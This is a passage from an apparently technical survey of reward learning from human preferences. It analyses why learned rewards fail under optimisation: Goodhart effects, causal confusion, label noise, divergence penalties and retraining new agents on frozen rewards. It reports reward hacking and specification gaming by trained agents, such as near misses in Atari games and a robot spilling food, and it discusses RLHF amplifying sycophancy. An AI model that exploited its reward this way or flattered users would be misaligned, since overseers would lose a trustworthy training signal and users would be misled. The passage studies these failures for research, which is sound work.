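When optimisation is weak, $\beta$ is large and $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + \hat r/\beta$. Write $\bar r_c$ for the class's mean predicted reward and $\bar r$ for the mean over all behaviour, both under the starting policy. The share is then approximately

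$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right).$$

A class of behaviour therefore becomes more common under weak optimisation when its mean reward exceeds the starting policy's average, even if good behaviour scores higher still. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this result to explain why language models agree more often with users' false beliefs after preference training. Agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. *CriticHack* tests the same rule on robots.

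Suppose a feeding robot's starting policy feeds the patient in 20% of episodes, carries the spoon behind the patient's head in 10% and spills the food on the way in 70%. A learned reward scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so the policy's starting average is 0.32. Feeding the patient and carrying the spoon behind the head both score above that average. The true reward is the share of episodes in which the patient is fed.

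| Penalty $\beta$ | Feeds the patient | Goes behind the head | Spills | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 30% | 17% | 53% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 43% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 58% | 0.1% | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.90 |

Success first rises because feeding and going behind the head both replace spilling. It peaks when the average predicted reward reaches 0.8, the score for feeding. After that, feeding scores below average, and the higher-scoring error of going behind the head increasingly replaces it. A researcher who stopped at $\beta = 0.2$ would see success more than double and might miss that the robot now goes behind the head in 43% of episodes.

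Swapping the two high scores, so that feeding gets 0.9 and going behind the head gets 0.8, prevents the eventual collapse. The error still grows at first, from 10% to 22% at $\beta = 0.2$, before falling below 1% at $\beta = 0.02$. Moderate optimisation can therefore increase a particular failure even when the reward ranks the right outcome first.

The rule about means fails when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose that half of all replies are accurate and always score 0.5. The other half flatter the user, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 1, so the flattering replies average 0.01. At $\beta = 1$ their share falls from 50% to 38%, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it rises to more than 99%, and almost all of them are replies that score 1. Shapira and colleagues describe this kind of reversal and also analyse best-of-n sampling, in which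 only the order of the scores matters. A larger $n$ also shifts the selection towards the highest-scoring replies.

These formulas describe an ideal optimum. Algorithms such as PPO approach it only if they train for long enough and the network can represent the target distribution. Any behaviour with zero probability under the starting policy also has zero probability at the optimum, however high its reward.

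### Noise in the scores

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it. In regressional Goodhart, choosing behaviour for its high score also selects for noise that happened to raise the score. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads into a region where the relation between score and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the distinction to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

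For the regressional case, suppose that the learned reward equals the true reward $r$ plus independent noise with mean zero, and that both are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true reward at a given predicted reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \mu + (\hat r - \mu)\,\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

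where $\mu$ is the average true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 0.8, and behaviour that scores 3 points above average is really 2.4 points better on average. The true-reward curve rises less steeply than the predicted one, but it keeps rising.

The same assumptions link that fraction to held-out accuracy. Wen and colleagues express the link as an integral and solve it numerically, but it reduces to an accuracy of $1 - \theta/180°$, where $\tan\theta = \sigma_\varepsilon/\sigma_r$. For the Reacher reward's accuracy of 96.6%, $\theta$ is about 6.1° and the fraction is 0.989. If noise of this kind were the only fault, almost 99% of any gain in predicted reward would be real. The policy that spins the arm should then have beaten the reference policy on true reward, but it did far worse. Real returns are not exactly normal, but a discrepancy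 this large suggests a different kind of error.

If the noise $\varepsilon$ in a learned reward is independent of the true reward $r$, optimising the learned reward under the exponential tilt gives the same distribution of true reward as optimising $r$ itself at the same $\beta$. The weight $e^{(r+\varepsilon)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{r/\beta}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, and the second factor cancels from the distribution of true reward because it has the same average at every value of $r$. The policy does move further from the starting policy, because it also favours outputs that the noise happens to overrate.

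The cancellation requires the average of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are too common for this average to be finite at any $\beta$. Suppose the error exceeds a large number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Replies with errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million, and their errors average 2,000. Raising their share to 1% adds about 20 points to the average predicted reward at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the share of replies with errors above a million to 0.001% gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.00015. Nearly all replies stay the same, so true reward hardly changes however high the predicted reward goes.

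*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores if the error has a power-law tail that is thicker than the goal's. The effect is weak when the error is normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open-source reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Their reassuring result for light-tailed error requires the error to be independent of true reward, and they caution that real errors probably are not.

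### Error outside the data

The error of a causally confused reward depends on the features, but a researcher could easily mistake it for independent noise in the data. In the two-feature example, the learned reward minus the true reward is $0.5(z - x)$, which has a standard deviation of 0.005 in the data. At the optimised policy's choice of $x = 0$ and $z = 10$, the error is 5, or a thousand standard deviations. Held-out pairs measure the error's spread in the data and contain almost no information about its size at the point the policy chooses.

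Predicted and true reward can rise together before they diverge. If the agent starts at $x = z = 0.5$ and improves the learned reward by small steps in the steepest direction, it raises both features equally until it reaches the limit at $x = z \approx 0.91$, where both rewards are 0.91. This is almost exactly where the training data end. Beyond this point the agent can raise $z$ only by lowering $x$, so predicted reward continues up to 5 while true reward falls to 0.

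In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, a stand-in for true reward rose and then fell under optimisation. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the learned reward may keep rising with length without limit, even though extra length eventually stops improving the answer.

The signed-distance error fits a form of the extremal effect that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which a simple formula is accurate over the observed range but selection moves to values where the formula's omitted terms matter. They distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the relation differs beyond some boundary. Training on a wider range of positions would help with either, but adding more positions from the same side of the face would not.

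The two-feature example also involves what Gao and colleagues call causal Goodhart, in which the agent raises a correlate of the goal directly without advancing the goal itself. They expect this to look much like the regressional effect, with effort going into a feature that brings no true reward. In the harmless variant, for example, raising $z$ achieves nothing but takes nothing away from $x$. True reward falls only when raising the correlate uses up something the true cause needs, or when the correlate itself becomes harmful at high values.

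A researcher can use these predictions to interpret curves of predicted and true reward recorded at several strengths of optimisation. If the error is light-tailed independent noise, true reward should rise more slowly than predicted reward but not fall. A flat true-reward curve is ambiguous, since noise, a harmless correlate or a policy already at the task's maximum could each produce it. A fall from a peak suggests extremal error, though heavy-tailed noise can also cause one. Under the tilt, or when everything above a threshold score is selected, independent noise of either kind cannot push expected true reward below the starting policy's level. If true reward drops below that level, and the optimiser works properly when given the true reward, the learned reward is favouring behaviour that is worse than the starting policy's average.

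## Robot and grid-world experiments: what makes a learned reward fail the test

The Reacher reward failed the test despite 96.6% held-out accuracy, but an engineer cannot tell from that result alone what to change. Tien and colleagues therefore varied the network's inputs, its size, the quality of the labels, and whether the network could observe everything the labels depended on. They changed one of these at a time and retrained both the reward and the policy. The training sets again held 780, 7,140 or 52,326 computer-labelled pairs.

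### Irrelevant inputs

In Reacher, 8 of the network's 13 inputs are nuisance features. Tien and colleagues removed these step by step, using 7,140 pairs, and the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Held-out accuracy also rose slightly. The training pairs therefore contained some evidence against the nuisance features, but too little for the network to learn to ignore them.

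In Feeding, by contrast, removing all 21 nuisance features from the network's 40 inputs brought no improvement. The main fault there, the signed-distance error, involves a true cause.

In these tasks the nuisance features correlate only loosely with the true reward. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* covers the extreme case, in which a nuisance feature predicts every label. A simulated robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes, which is always red in the training data for the picking task. The learned reward ordered 98% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. When the network received camera images instead of state variables, the swap reduced its accuracy from 83% to 17%, which shows that it was mostly following colour.

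Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the ordinary method, because every extra pair contained the same coincidence. Training one network on four tasks helped more, since the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. On images, accuracy for picking with swapped colours rose from 17% to 53%. The researchers broke the correlation by changing the scene themselves, whereas in the optimisation test the policy's behaviour breaks it. The accuracies therefore show what the reward relied on, but not whether optimisation would have exposed that reliance.

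### The size of the network

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, larger reward networks did not reliably produce better policies, even though they can represent more complicated rewards. Policy performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with 52,326 pairs. In Reacher with the same number of pairs, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 pairs, larger networks did worse, as one would expect from overfitting, and validation accuracy mostly agreed with policy performance at that data size.

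Enlarging the reward network also changed how far the policy moved from the reward's training data, as measured by estimated KL divergence. In Feeding, the divergence rose in both reported comparisons, from 25.4 to 32.8 and from 4.7 to 9.9. In Reacher, it fell from 64.2 to 57.7 in one comparison and rose from 22.2 to 88.9 in the other. A larger network can fit the training trajectories more closely without becoming more accurate on other trajectories.

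### Errors in the labels

The main experiments used perfect labels. To imitate fallible judges, Tien and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula with two numbers, a rationality $k$ and a discount $\gamma$:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{k R_B}}{e^{k R_A} + e^{k R_B}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Perfect labels correspond to an infinite $k$ and a $\gamma$ of 1. They tested four kinds of imperfect judge separately:

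- A random judge has $k = 1$, and so picks the worse of two trajectories 27% of the time when their returns differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5.
- A short-sighted judge has $\gamma = 0.99$. In a 50-step Reacher episode, the first step then counts 61% as much as the last.
- A skipping judge gives no answer when both trajectories fall below a threshold.
- A careless judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the difference.

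Policy performance dropped sharply while the learned rewards' held-out accuracy stayed high. Rewards trained on labels from the random and skipping judges were at least as accurate as the reward trained on perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. The skipping judge never gives a wrong label. It only leaves out comparisons between bad trajectories, which may be where the network learns how bad behaviours differ.

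Performance was worse with 52,326 pairs than with 7,140, although the random judge mislabelled similar shares of the two sets (2.9% and 2.7%), so more data did not average out the errors. Removing the nuisance features had not helped Feeding when the labels were perfect, but noisy labels and nuisance features together caused a large loss in performance. One plausible reason is that additional inputs give the network more ways to fit a wrong label.

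Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied labelling errors that depend on what the trajectories look like. In one version, the judge errs more often when two trajectories are similar; in another, when the forces at the robot's joints differ greatly between them. They corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels on simulated walking and manipulation tasks and averaged five runs. Some of these error patterns badly reduced the performance of RIME, a method meant to filter out wrong labels, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. On a two-legged walker, however, RIME performed better with errors linked to joint forces than with random ones. These experiments trained reward and policy together, so they measure how well the whole process tolerates noise and do not test a frozen reward.

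### Causes the network cannot observe

Hiding a cause from the reward network had the largest effect. In Feeding, Tien and colleagues compared a network that could observe the food particles with one that could not.

| Policy trained on | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, food visible | 126.120 | 97.3% |
| Learned reward, food hidden | −120.825 | 4.0% |
| True reward, food hidden from the policy | 128.933 | 99.0% |

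The last row shows that a policy can feed the patient without seeing the food if its reward is correct. With the food hidden from the learned reward, the robot still moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward network had put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and on a joint angle and two action components that should not have mattered.

A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. If each average covers three seeds, as in the main experiments, an average of 97.3% means no seed was below 91.9%, and an average of 4.0% means none was above 12%. In the main results, however, a Feeding reward that could also observe the food led to a success rate of only 60.3%. Either results vary a lot between seeds, or another difference between the two experiments, such as network size, explains why this rate is 37 points lower.

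### Causes that the network must combine

In Itch Scratching, the network failed even though its inputs were in principle enough to work out when a scratch had happened. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and presses with no more than a maximum force. The inputs include the tool's current and previous positions and the forces.

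Tien and colleagues tried adding data, enlarging the network, using perfect labels and removing the nuisance features, but the robot still did not learn to scratch. Performance improved greatly when they added an input, "scratched", that indicates whether the robot has just completed a valid scratch. They suspect that the network relies on a few variables that correlate with reward throughout a trajectory, and fails to learn a relation in which each variable matters only in combination with the others.

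Adding this input by hand solves most of the learning problem, because the true reward contains a term for exactly this event. The experiment therefore shows where the difficulty lies but doesn't remove it. An engineer who can write down the right compound feature already knows a good part of the reward, and nobody knows that much about the reward for a robot scrambling an egg.

### Does the policy move further when the reward is worse?

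If a confused reward drives the policy away from the data the reward was trained on, a worse reward should produce a larger divergence. Tien and colleagues' estimates mostly follow this pattern.

| Task | Condition expected to be worse | Divergence without it | Divergence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Nuisance features present | 6.985 | 4.732 |
| Itch Scratching | Nuisance features present | 8.570 | 18.749 |
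| Feeding, with nuisance features | Random judge | 4.732 | 13.188 |
| Feeding, without nuisance features | Random judge | 6.985 | 8.046 |
| Reacher, 7,140 pairs | Random judge | 6.762 | 8.856 |
| Reacher, 52,326 pairs | Random judge | 7.365 | 6.739 |
| Feeding | Food hidden | 4.732 | 45.731 |
| Itch Scratching | No "scratched" input | 8.570 | 15.553 |

The divergence rises in six of the eight comparisons and falls slightly in the other two, where the change may be noise. The fall in Feeding is also consistent with the finding that removing nuisance features did not help there. The jump when the food is hidden is worth investigating, but a difference of two or three points is weak evidence of which reward is better.

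### Penalising the shift

Tien and colleagues found that penalising the policy for leaving the region where the learned reward is accurate made performance worse. They trained a classifier like the one they used to measure the shift, froze it, and multiplied its divergence estimate by a weight of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. They then subtracted the result from the learned reward. None of the weights helped. Their explanation is that the policy could exploit the classifier's output too, because it was also learned.

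This is plausible, because the frozen classifier was trained on only two kinds of behaviour. Policy training can find a third kind that has a high learned reward and is misclassified as familiar data. An accurate penalty would not necessarily have ruled out good behaviour. If each of the expert's six noise levels supplied a sixth of the data, nothing is more than six times as common in the noise-free expert's behaviour as in the data overall, so that expert's divergence from the data is at most $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$.

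In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) got better results by retraining the classifier in alternation with the policy. They penalised the policy for visiting states and actions that were rare under a trusted base policy. In a traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Optimising a flawed reward without the penalty lowered this to −57,380, while optimising it with the penalty raised it to −1,150. Policies trained this way also earned a higher true reward than the base policy in simulations of pandemic control and insulin dosing and in a small grid world.

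They preferred the chi-squared divergence to KL because it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If the policy does something 100 times as often as the base policy, that behaviour contributes in proportion to 99 under chi-squared and to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ under KL. The comparison with the frozen classifier isn't clean, though, because people wrote the flawed rewards in these four environments by hand. The reported results also use the best penalty weight for each method, which can be identified only by measuring true reward.

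Sometimes no weight on the divergence penalty works. Suppose a safe policy scores 0 on the flawed reward, a better policy scores 10 at a divergence of 2 from the safe one, and a policy that exploits the flaw scores 100 at a divergence of 4. The better policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 5, but it beats the exploit only if the weight is above 45. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked whether a workable weight existed in four grid worlds, with ten seeds each. In one of them, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no seed had a workable weight. In another, between 40% and 100% of seeds had one, depending on how the researchers measured the divergence and derived action probabilities. The penalty works only if the exploit diverges enough, relative to the reward it gains,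 that a weight large enough to rule it out still allows the real improvement.

### Confusing Minigrid

Tien and colleagues used existing tasks, while Chen and colleagues built six small grid-world tasks, called Confusing Minigrid, so they could add the misleading cue themselves.

Three of the tasks use the glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal cell. Dynamic Obstacles adds obstacles that appear at random and sometimes stop the agent away from the goal, so the recordings contain more cases where still water does not mean success. Lava adds a row of harmful cells with one gap. The environment stays the same between reward learning and testing in these three tasks, so the cue misleads only if the policy begins to exploit it.

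In the other three tasks, the researchers also change the environment. During training, the goal is in its usual place (Lava-Position), the correct door is in the upper wall (Go to Door) and the key is yellow (Fetch), each with 90% probability. These regularities disappear at test time.

The recordings came from a nearly random policy, an expert and a policy of intermediate skill. Poor recordings made up at most 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failures are too costly to collect. The researchers fitted a reward to 300 comparisons, or 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door, and trained a policy on it for 500,000 steps. They compared this baseline with their query method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), with the same number of human answers for each.

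| Task | Misleading cue | True return, baseline | True return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Still water | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Still water | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Goal's usual place | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Key's usual colour | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
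| Go to Door | Door's usual wall | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

The baseline's results on the water tasks varied widely, and this variation matters more than the averages. With the same kind of data and the same method, some seeds produced a reward for reaching the goal and others produced a reward for the spurious cue. A researcher who trained only one reward and got a good seed would have concluded that the data were fine.

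IMPEC obtains more labels from each human answer. It keeps the recordings in a ranked chain and selects the new recording whose rank would give the most information about the network's weights. It places that recording by requesting comparisons with others in the chain, starting near the rank that the half-trained reward predicts. In a chain of 30, even a plain binary search needs only five answers if the judge makes no errors. The method then infers how the new recording compares with all 30, because a recording that beats the tenth also beats everything below it. However, one wrong answer can misplace a recording and create many wrong labels at once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and kept label noise low.

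The evidence that IMPEC helps is suggestive but weak. With five seeds per task, only Lava-Position has a p-value below 0.05, and a strict correction for testing six tasks would lower the threshold to about 0.008. In a separate set of 25 seeds, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with the baseline. Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.082 for this difference, but a one-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives 0.12. They counted a run as failed if its average true return was 10 or less, so some failures may have come from policy training rather than the reward.

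More data also helped the baseline. With 900 comparisons some runs still failed, but with 1,500 its results were about as consistent as IMPEC's. IMPEC used 300 human answers in total, starting with 150 random pairs. More data did not help in the two-cube experiment, where no training pair contradicted the cue. The water recordings include some pairs that contradict the cue, so a larger sample contains more of them.

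### Choosing better comparisons

Selecting informative pairs is not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues also tried an existing method that picks the pair expected to reduce uncertainty most, and its average return was below the baseline's in four of the six tasks. In the 25-seed experiment, dropping the ranking step raised failures from 2 to 6, the same as the baseline. Methods that select informative pairs rely on the network's own uncertainty, which may be low where it has learned the wrong feature.

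Another approach is to label comparisons of the behaviour that the learned reward produces. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, labelled comparisons of them with one another and with the older data, and updated both reward and policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still had low test error and the policy still performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, found that fresh comparisons kept policies from exploiting the reward. Tien and colleagues call their attempt preliminary, and a different schedule might have worked.

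Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) had more success with a related idea in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a hand-written reward, train a policy on it, and collect comparisons between that policy and a reference policy. They use these comparisons to learn a correction, designed mainly to lower the reward for behaviour that was scored too highly, and then repeat the cycle. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. Their problem was easier than the one Tien and colleagues faced because the starting reward was already roughly right.

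People can also supply information that a bare choice leaves out. In the two-cube experiment, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* added a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each preference label and trained the network to predict the preference from the part of its representation that matched the reason. With the colours swapped, accuracy on the picking task rose from 54% to 82% when the network learned two tasks together, and was 78% when only a quarter of the labels had reasons. Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often than policies trained on rewards learned without reasons. The reasons were computer-generated and always correct.

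In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead had the robot direct its questions at features that earlier demonstrations had covered poorly, and assume that apparently irrelevant objects did not matter. After five questions, this improved the reward of the selected behaviour by 13.0%, averaged over 20 simulated configurations. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to attend to improved the result further. Merker and colleagues evaluated each learned reward by selecting the 20 trajectories it scored highest from a fixed test set of about 10,000. This is mild optimisation, because it can only choose among behaviours resembling the training data, so it could never discover something like the spinning arm.

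### Synthetic labels, simple rewards and few seeds

Computed labels make these experiments possible, since they let a researcher change one factor and measure the true reward exactly. They alone do not explain the failures, because in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment a person supplied the labels and the reward still failed under strong search. But the sizes of the effects may be different with human data, because human errors follow patterns that a fixed error rate does not capture.

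The true rewards are short formulas over a few measured quantities, but the results still differ between set-ups. Opryshko and colleagues fitted a reward network on a version of Reacher whose observations include the same nuisance features, froze it and trained a policy on it. Across ten seeds, the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward. The same was true in four of their other six tasks. Their network learned from the numerical reward at every step, while Tien and colleagues' network learned only which of two whole trajectories was better. The source of the data and the training algorithm also differed, so the labels alone may not explain the contrast. Still, the Reacher result shows that nuisance features are not enough to make a learned reward fail.

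Their results also show that experiments with few seeds can miss rare failures. In Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, one seed in ten produced a policy that exploited errors in the frozen reward. Its predicted return was enormous, but its true reward collapsed. If a failure occurs in a tenth of runs, an experiment with three seeds has a 73% chance of missing it. Three seeds are enough to detect the effect of hiding the food in Feeding, but not to rank network sizes or to show that a remedy has removed a rare fault.

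These experiments show that each factor can make a learned reward fail on particular tasks, but not how common causal confusion is. Tien and colleagues selected their main tasks because those tasks exhibit reward misidentification, and Chen and colleagues designed theirs to provoke it. Estimating how often it happens would require a sample of tasks that were not chosen for their failures.

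## Training a new agent from scratch on a frozen reward

In most of the experiments so far, researchers finished fitting the reward before they trained a policy on it. Christiano and colleagues instead updated the two together. An agent trained this way can perform well even if the finished reward could not train a new agent from scratch.

This can happen because the labels cover only what the original agent did. If it drifted into behaviour that the reward overrated, the next batch of labels lowered the reward there, but nothing corrected errors in states it never reached. A new agent explores differently and may reach those states. The original agent also never had to learn from scratch on the finished reward. It started on earlier versions, fitted to clips of its own unskilled behaviour, and was already skilled by the time the reward was final.

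Freezing the reward and training a new agent from scratch tests whether the reward works without the agent it was learned with. McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who needs a policy only for the original environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward. But they argue that a method whose reward works only with the original agent has learned a policy rather than a reward. Such a reward is of little use to anyone who later wants to train a different network or use a stronger algorithm.

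### Near misses in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* contains an early version of this test. The researchers trained agents on nine games, using human demonstrations and comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program labelled the clips by their game score, with 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more during training. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it.

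In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training continued, its predicted reward rose steeply while its game score collapsed. The later agent therefore had a higher predicted reward but a lower true reward than its earlier version. This inversion indicates that the learned reward is wrong, and detecting it requires no separate reference policy. The published curves show only one seed per game.

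*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of cases in which a system meets the literal objective but misses its purpose, reports that the agent in Hero fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent moved as if to grab a key but did not grab it. In Private Eye, it acted as if it was about to capture a suspect but did not. The learned reward was high when the agent approached a scoring event, whether or not it then scored.

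Comparing whole clips makes this error easy to learn. Each clip has 25 steps, and the label depends only on the clip's total score. Suppose a learned reward gives its points two steps before the agent takes the key. Of the 27 possible clips that contain either moment, 23 contain both, and in those 23 the total is the same as if the timing were right. Competent players who reach for the key usually take it, so few clips show a failed reach. A new agent can reach, back off and reach again, collecting the predicted reward each time.

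The researchers had plotted learned against true reward for the original agents' behaviour, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The rewards learned from computed labels matched the score reasonably well in most games, including Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. These plots could not show what would happen when another agent repeated the near misses.

While labelling continued, the researchers saw temporary drops in score as predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. They saw persistent exploitation only after freezing the feedback.

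### A better original agent and a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes a reward fail with new agents. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the original agent trained while its reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps. They always used 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds, so longer training only increased the number of steps between rounds, from about 20,000 to about 160,000.

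The researchers ran reward learning ten times for each budget. They then froze each learned reward and trained five new agents on it, for a total of 50 per budget. The new agents used SAC with the same settings as the original agents, which were trained alongside the rewards. With a larger budget, the original agents earned a higher true return but the new agents earned a lower one, so judging the rewards by the original agents would have led to the wrong choice of budget.

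They attribute this to data coverage. With a large budget, the agent has already improved a lot by the time judges see much of its behaviour. In the example they plot for 8 million steps, nearly all the labelled clips have high true reward, whereas the clips from a run with 1 million steps cover the whole range. They suggest that the reward overfits to good running and learns little about the transition from bad running to good. Such a reward gives poor guidance to a new agent, which begins with random movements.

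This fits the results, but McKinney and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. The budget changes the whole course of training, not only the mix of clips, so a more direct experiment would keep the 8-million-step agent, replace some of its labelled clips with clips of poor running, and check whether new agents recover.

McKinney and colleagues also scored the new agents only on true reward, so their results don't show how the learned reward fails. It may rank a bad runner above a good one, or it may rank them correctly but give beginners such similar rewards that a new agent never learns to run. The coverage explanation is compatible with either. In Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment with the largest dataset, the learned reward ranked the good runner far above the poor one trained on it, so a new agent can fail even when the reward ranks the two correctly. Scoring McKinney and colleagues'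 original and new agents with the same frozen reward would show which failure occurred.

In a 10 by 10 grid with a single goal, new agents did slightly better than the original ones, and a larger training budget did not noticeably hurt them. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original agent either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work at all. Either case would make the gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah unlikely.

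### Two rooms and five rewards

A larger grid world shows more clearly how missing data can mislead a new agent. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room. The true reward favours staying inside and ranges from −1 to +10 per cell. The original agent mostly stays inside, so the comparisons contain little information about the outside room.

McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training new agents by trial and error, which rules out a failed optimiser as the cause of poor returns. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The network had assigned high rewards to some outside cells, where the data hardly constrained it. When one of those rewards was higher than every reward inside, the best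 policy under the learned reward was to go to that cell.

An ensemble of five reward networks removed the failures. The researchers trained each network on a different random resample of the comparisons, put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them. Every new agent then did at least as well as its original, and the original agents performed about the same as before.

Averaging works here because the five networks tend to overrate different cells. Suppose the rewards for 200 unvisited cells are independent random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, and the best visited cell is worth 10. The chance that at least one unvisited cell exceeds 10 is about 71%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 and the chance to about two in a million. Real networks share most of their data and give neighbouring cells similar values, so the true benefit is smaller.

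The new agent starts from scratch, but it also optimises more thoroughly than the original, because the computation takes every cell into account, including those that an agent learning by trial and error might never find. Some of the failures may therefore come from the stronger optimisation rather than the fresh start.

The amount of training also matters in larger environments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the test on their repaired rewards by training new policies with different seeds, and these policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and a pandemic. In the insulin task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. They recommend using the same number of steps for the repair and the new training, but a reward that needs this precaution may still fail with a stronger optimiser.

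Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations instead of from comparisons, gives mixed results. *EvIL* (2024) reports that rewards from conventional methods consistently failed to train a new agent to optimal performance, even in the environment where the data came from. But in *f-IRL* (2020), agents trained from scratch on rewards from two such methods came close to the expert's return.

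### Fifty rounds of fresh comparisons

Continuing to label the agent's behaviour as it trains may not keep a reward sound, although the Atari results suggest that it does. Tien and colleagues labelled the latest policy's behaviour for 50 rounds, and this did not repair the reward. In each round, they compared the 10 new trajectories with one another and with every recorded one, then trained the reward for 10 more passes through the data and the policy for 100 more iterations.

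A shortage of fresh labels is unlikely to explain this. If there were 120 recorded trajectories at the start, each round added 45 comparisons among the new trajectories and 1,200 between new and recorded ones. Over 50 rounds, that makes 62,250 fresh comparisons, compared with 7,140 original ones. With the largest dataset, the fresh comparisons would still outnumber the original ones by three to one. Many of the fresh comparisons should also have contradicted the fault directly, by ranking a good recorded trajectory above the policy's latest behaviour.

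The starting point may explain the difference. In the Atari experiments, the reward was trained on the agent's own behaviour almost from the beginning. Tien and colleagues started with a network that had already learned the wrong features and a policy that already exploited them, and they adjusted both instead of starting again. The policy may also have found a new exploit whenever the labels removed an old one. Test error, true reward and success rate cannot show whether one fault persisted or new ones kept appearing. Scoring each round's trajectories with the rewards from earlier and later rounds could show which happened.

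The tasks and the standards of success also differ. Tien and colleagues chose tasks on which learned rewards fail. The Atari researchers found no persistent exploitation during joint training, but joint training can correct the exploits an agent finds and still produce a poor reward. In Seaquest, the jointly trained agent scored about 500, while an agent that received the true score at every step reached 12,400.

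### Missing data or causal confusion?

A new agent can fail for reasons other than causal confusion in the reward. In the two-room grid, the network's only input was the identity of the current cell, so it had no misleading feature to rely on. Its high values outside were arbitrary guesses about cells with little data. The Atari failures look more like causal confusion, because reaching for a key normally accompanies taking it, and the learned reward function rewarded reaching. The HalfCheetah results could come from causal confusion, from arbitrary guesses where data was scarce, or from a reward that ranks runners correctly but gives poor guidance to an agent that is just starting to learn.

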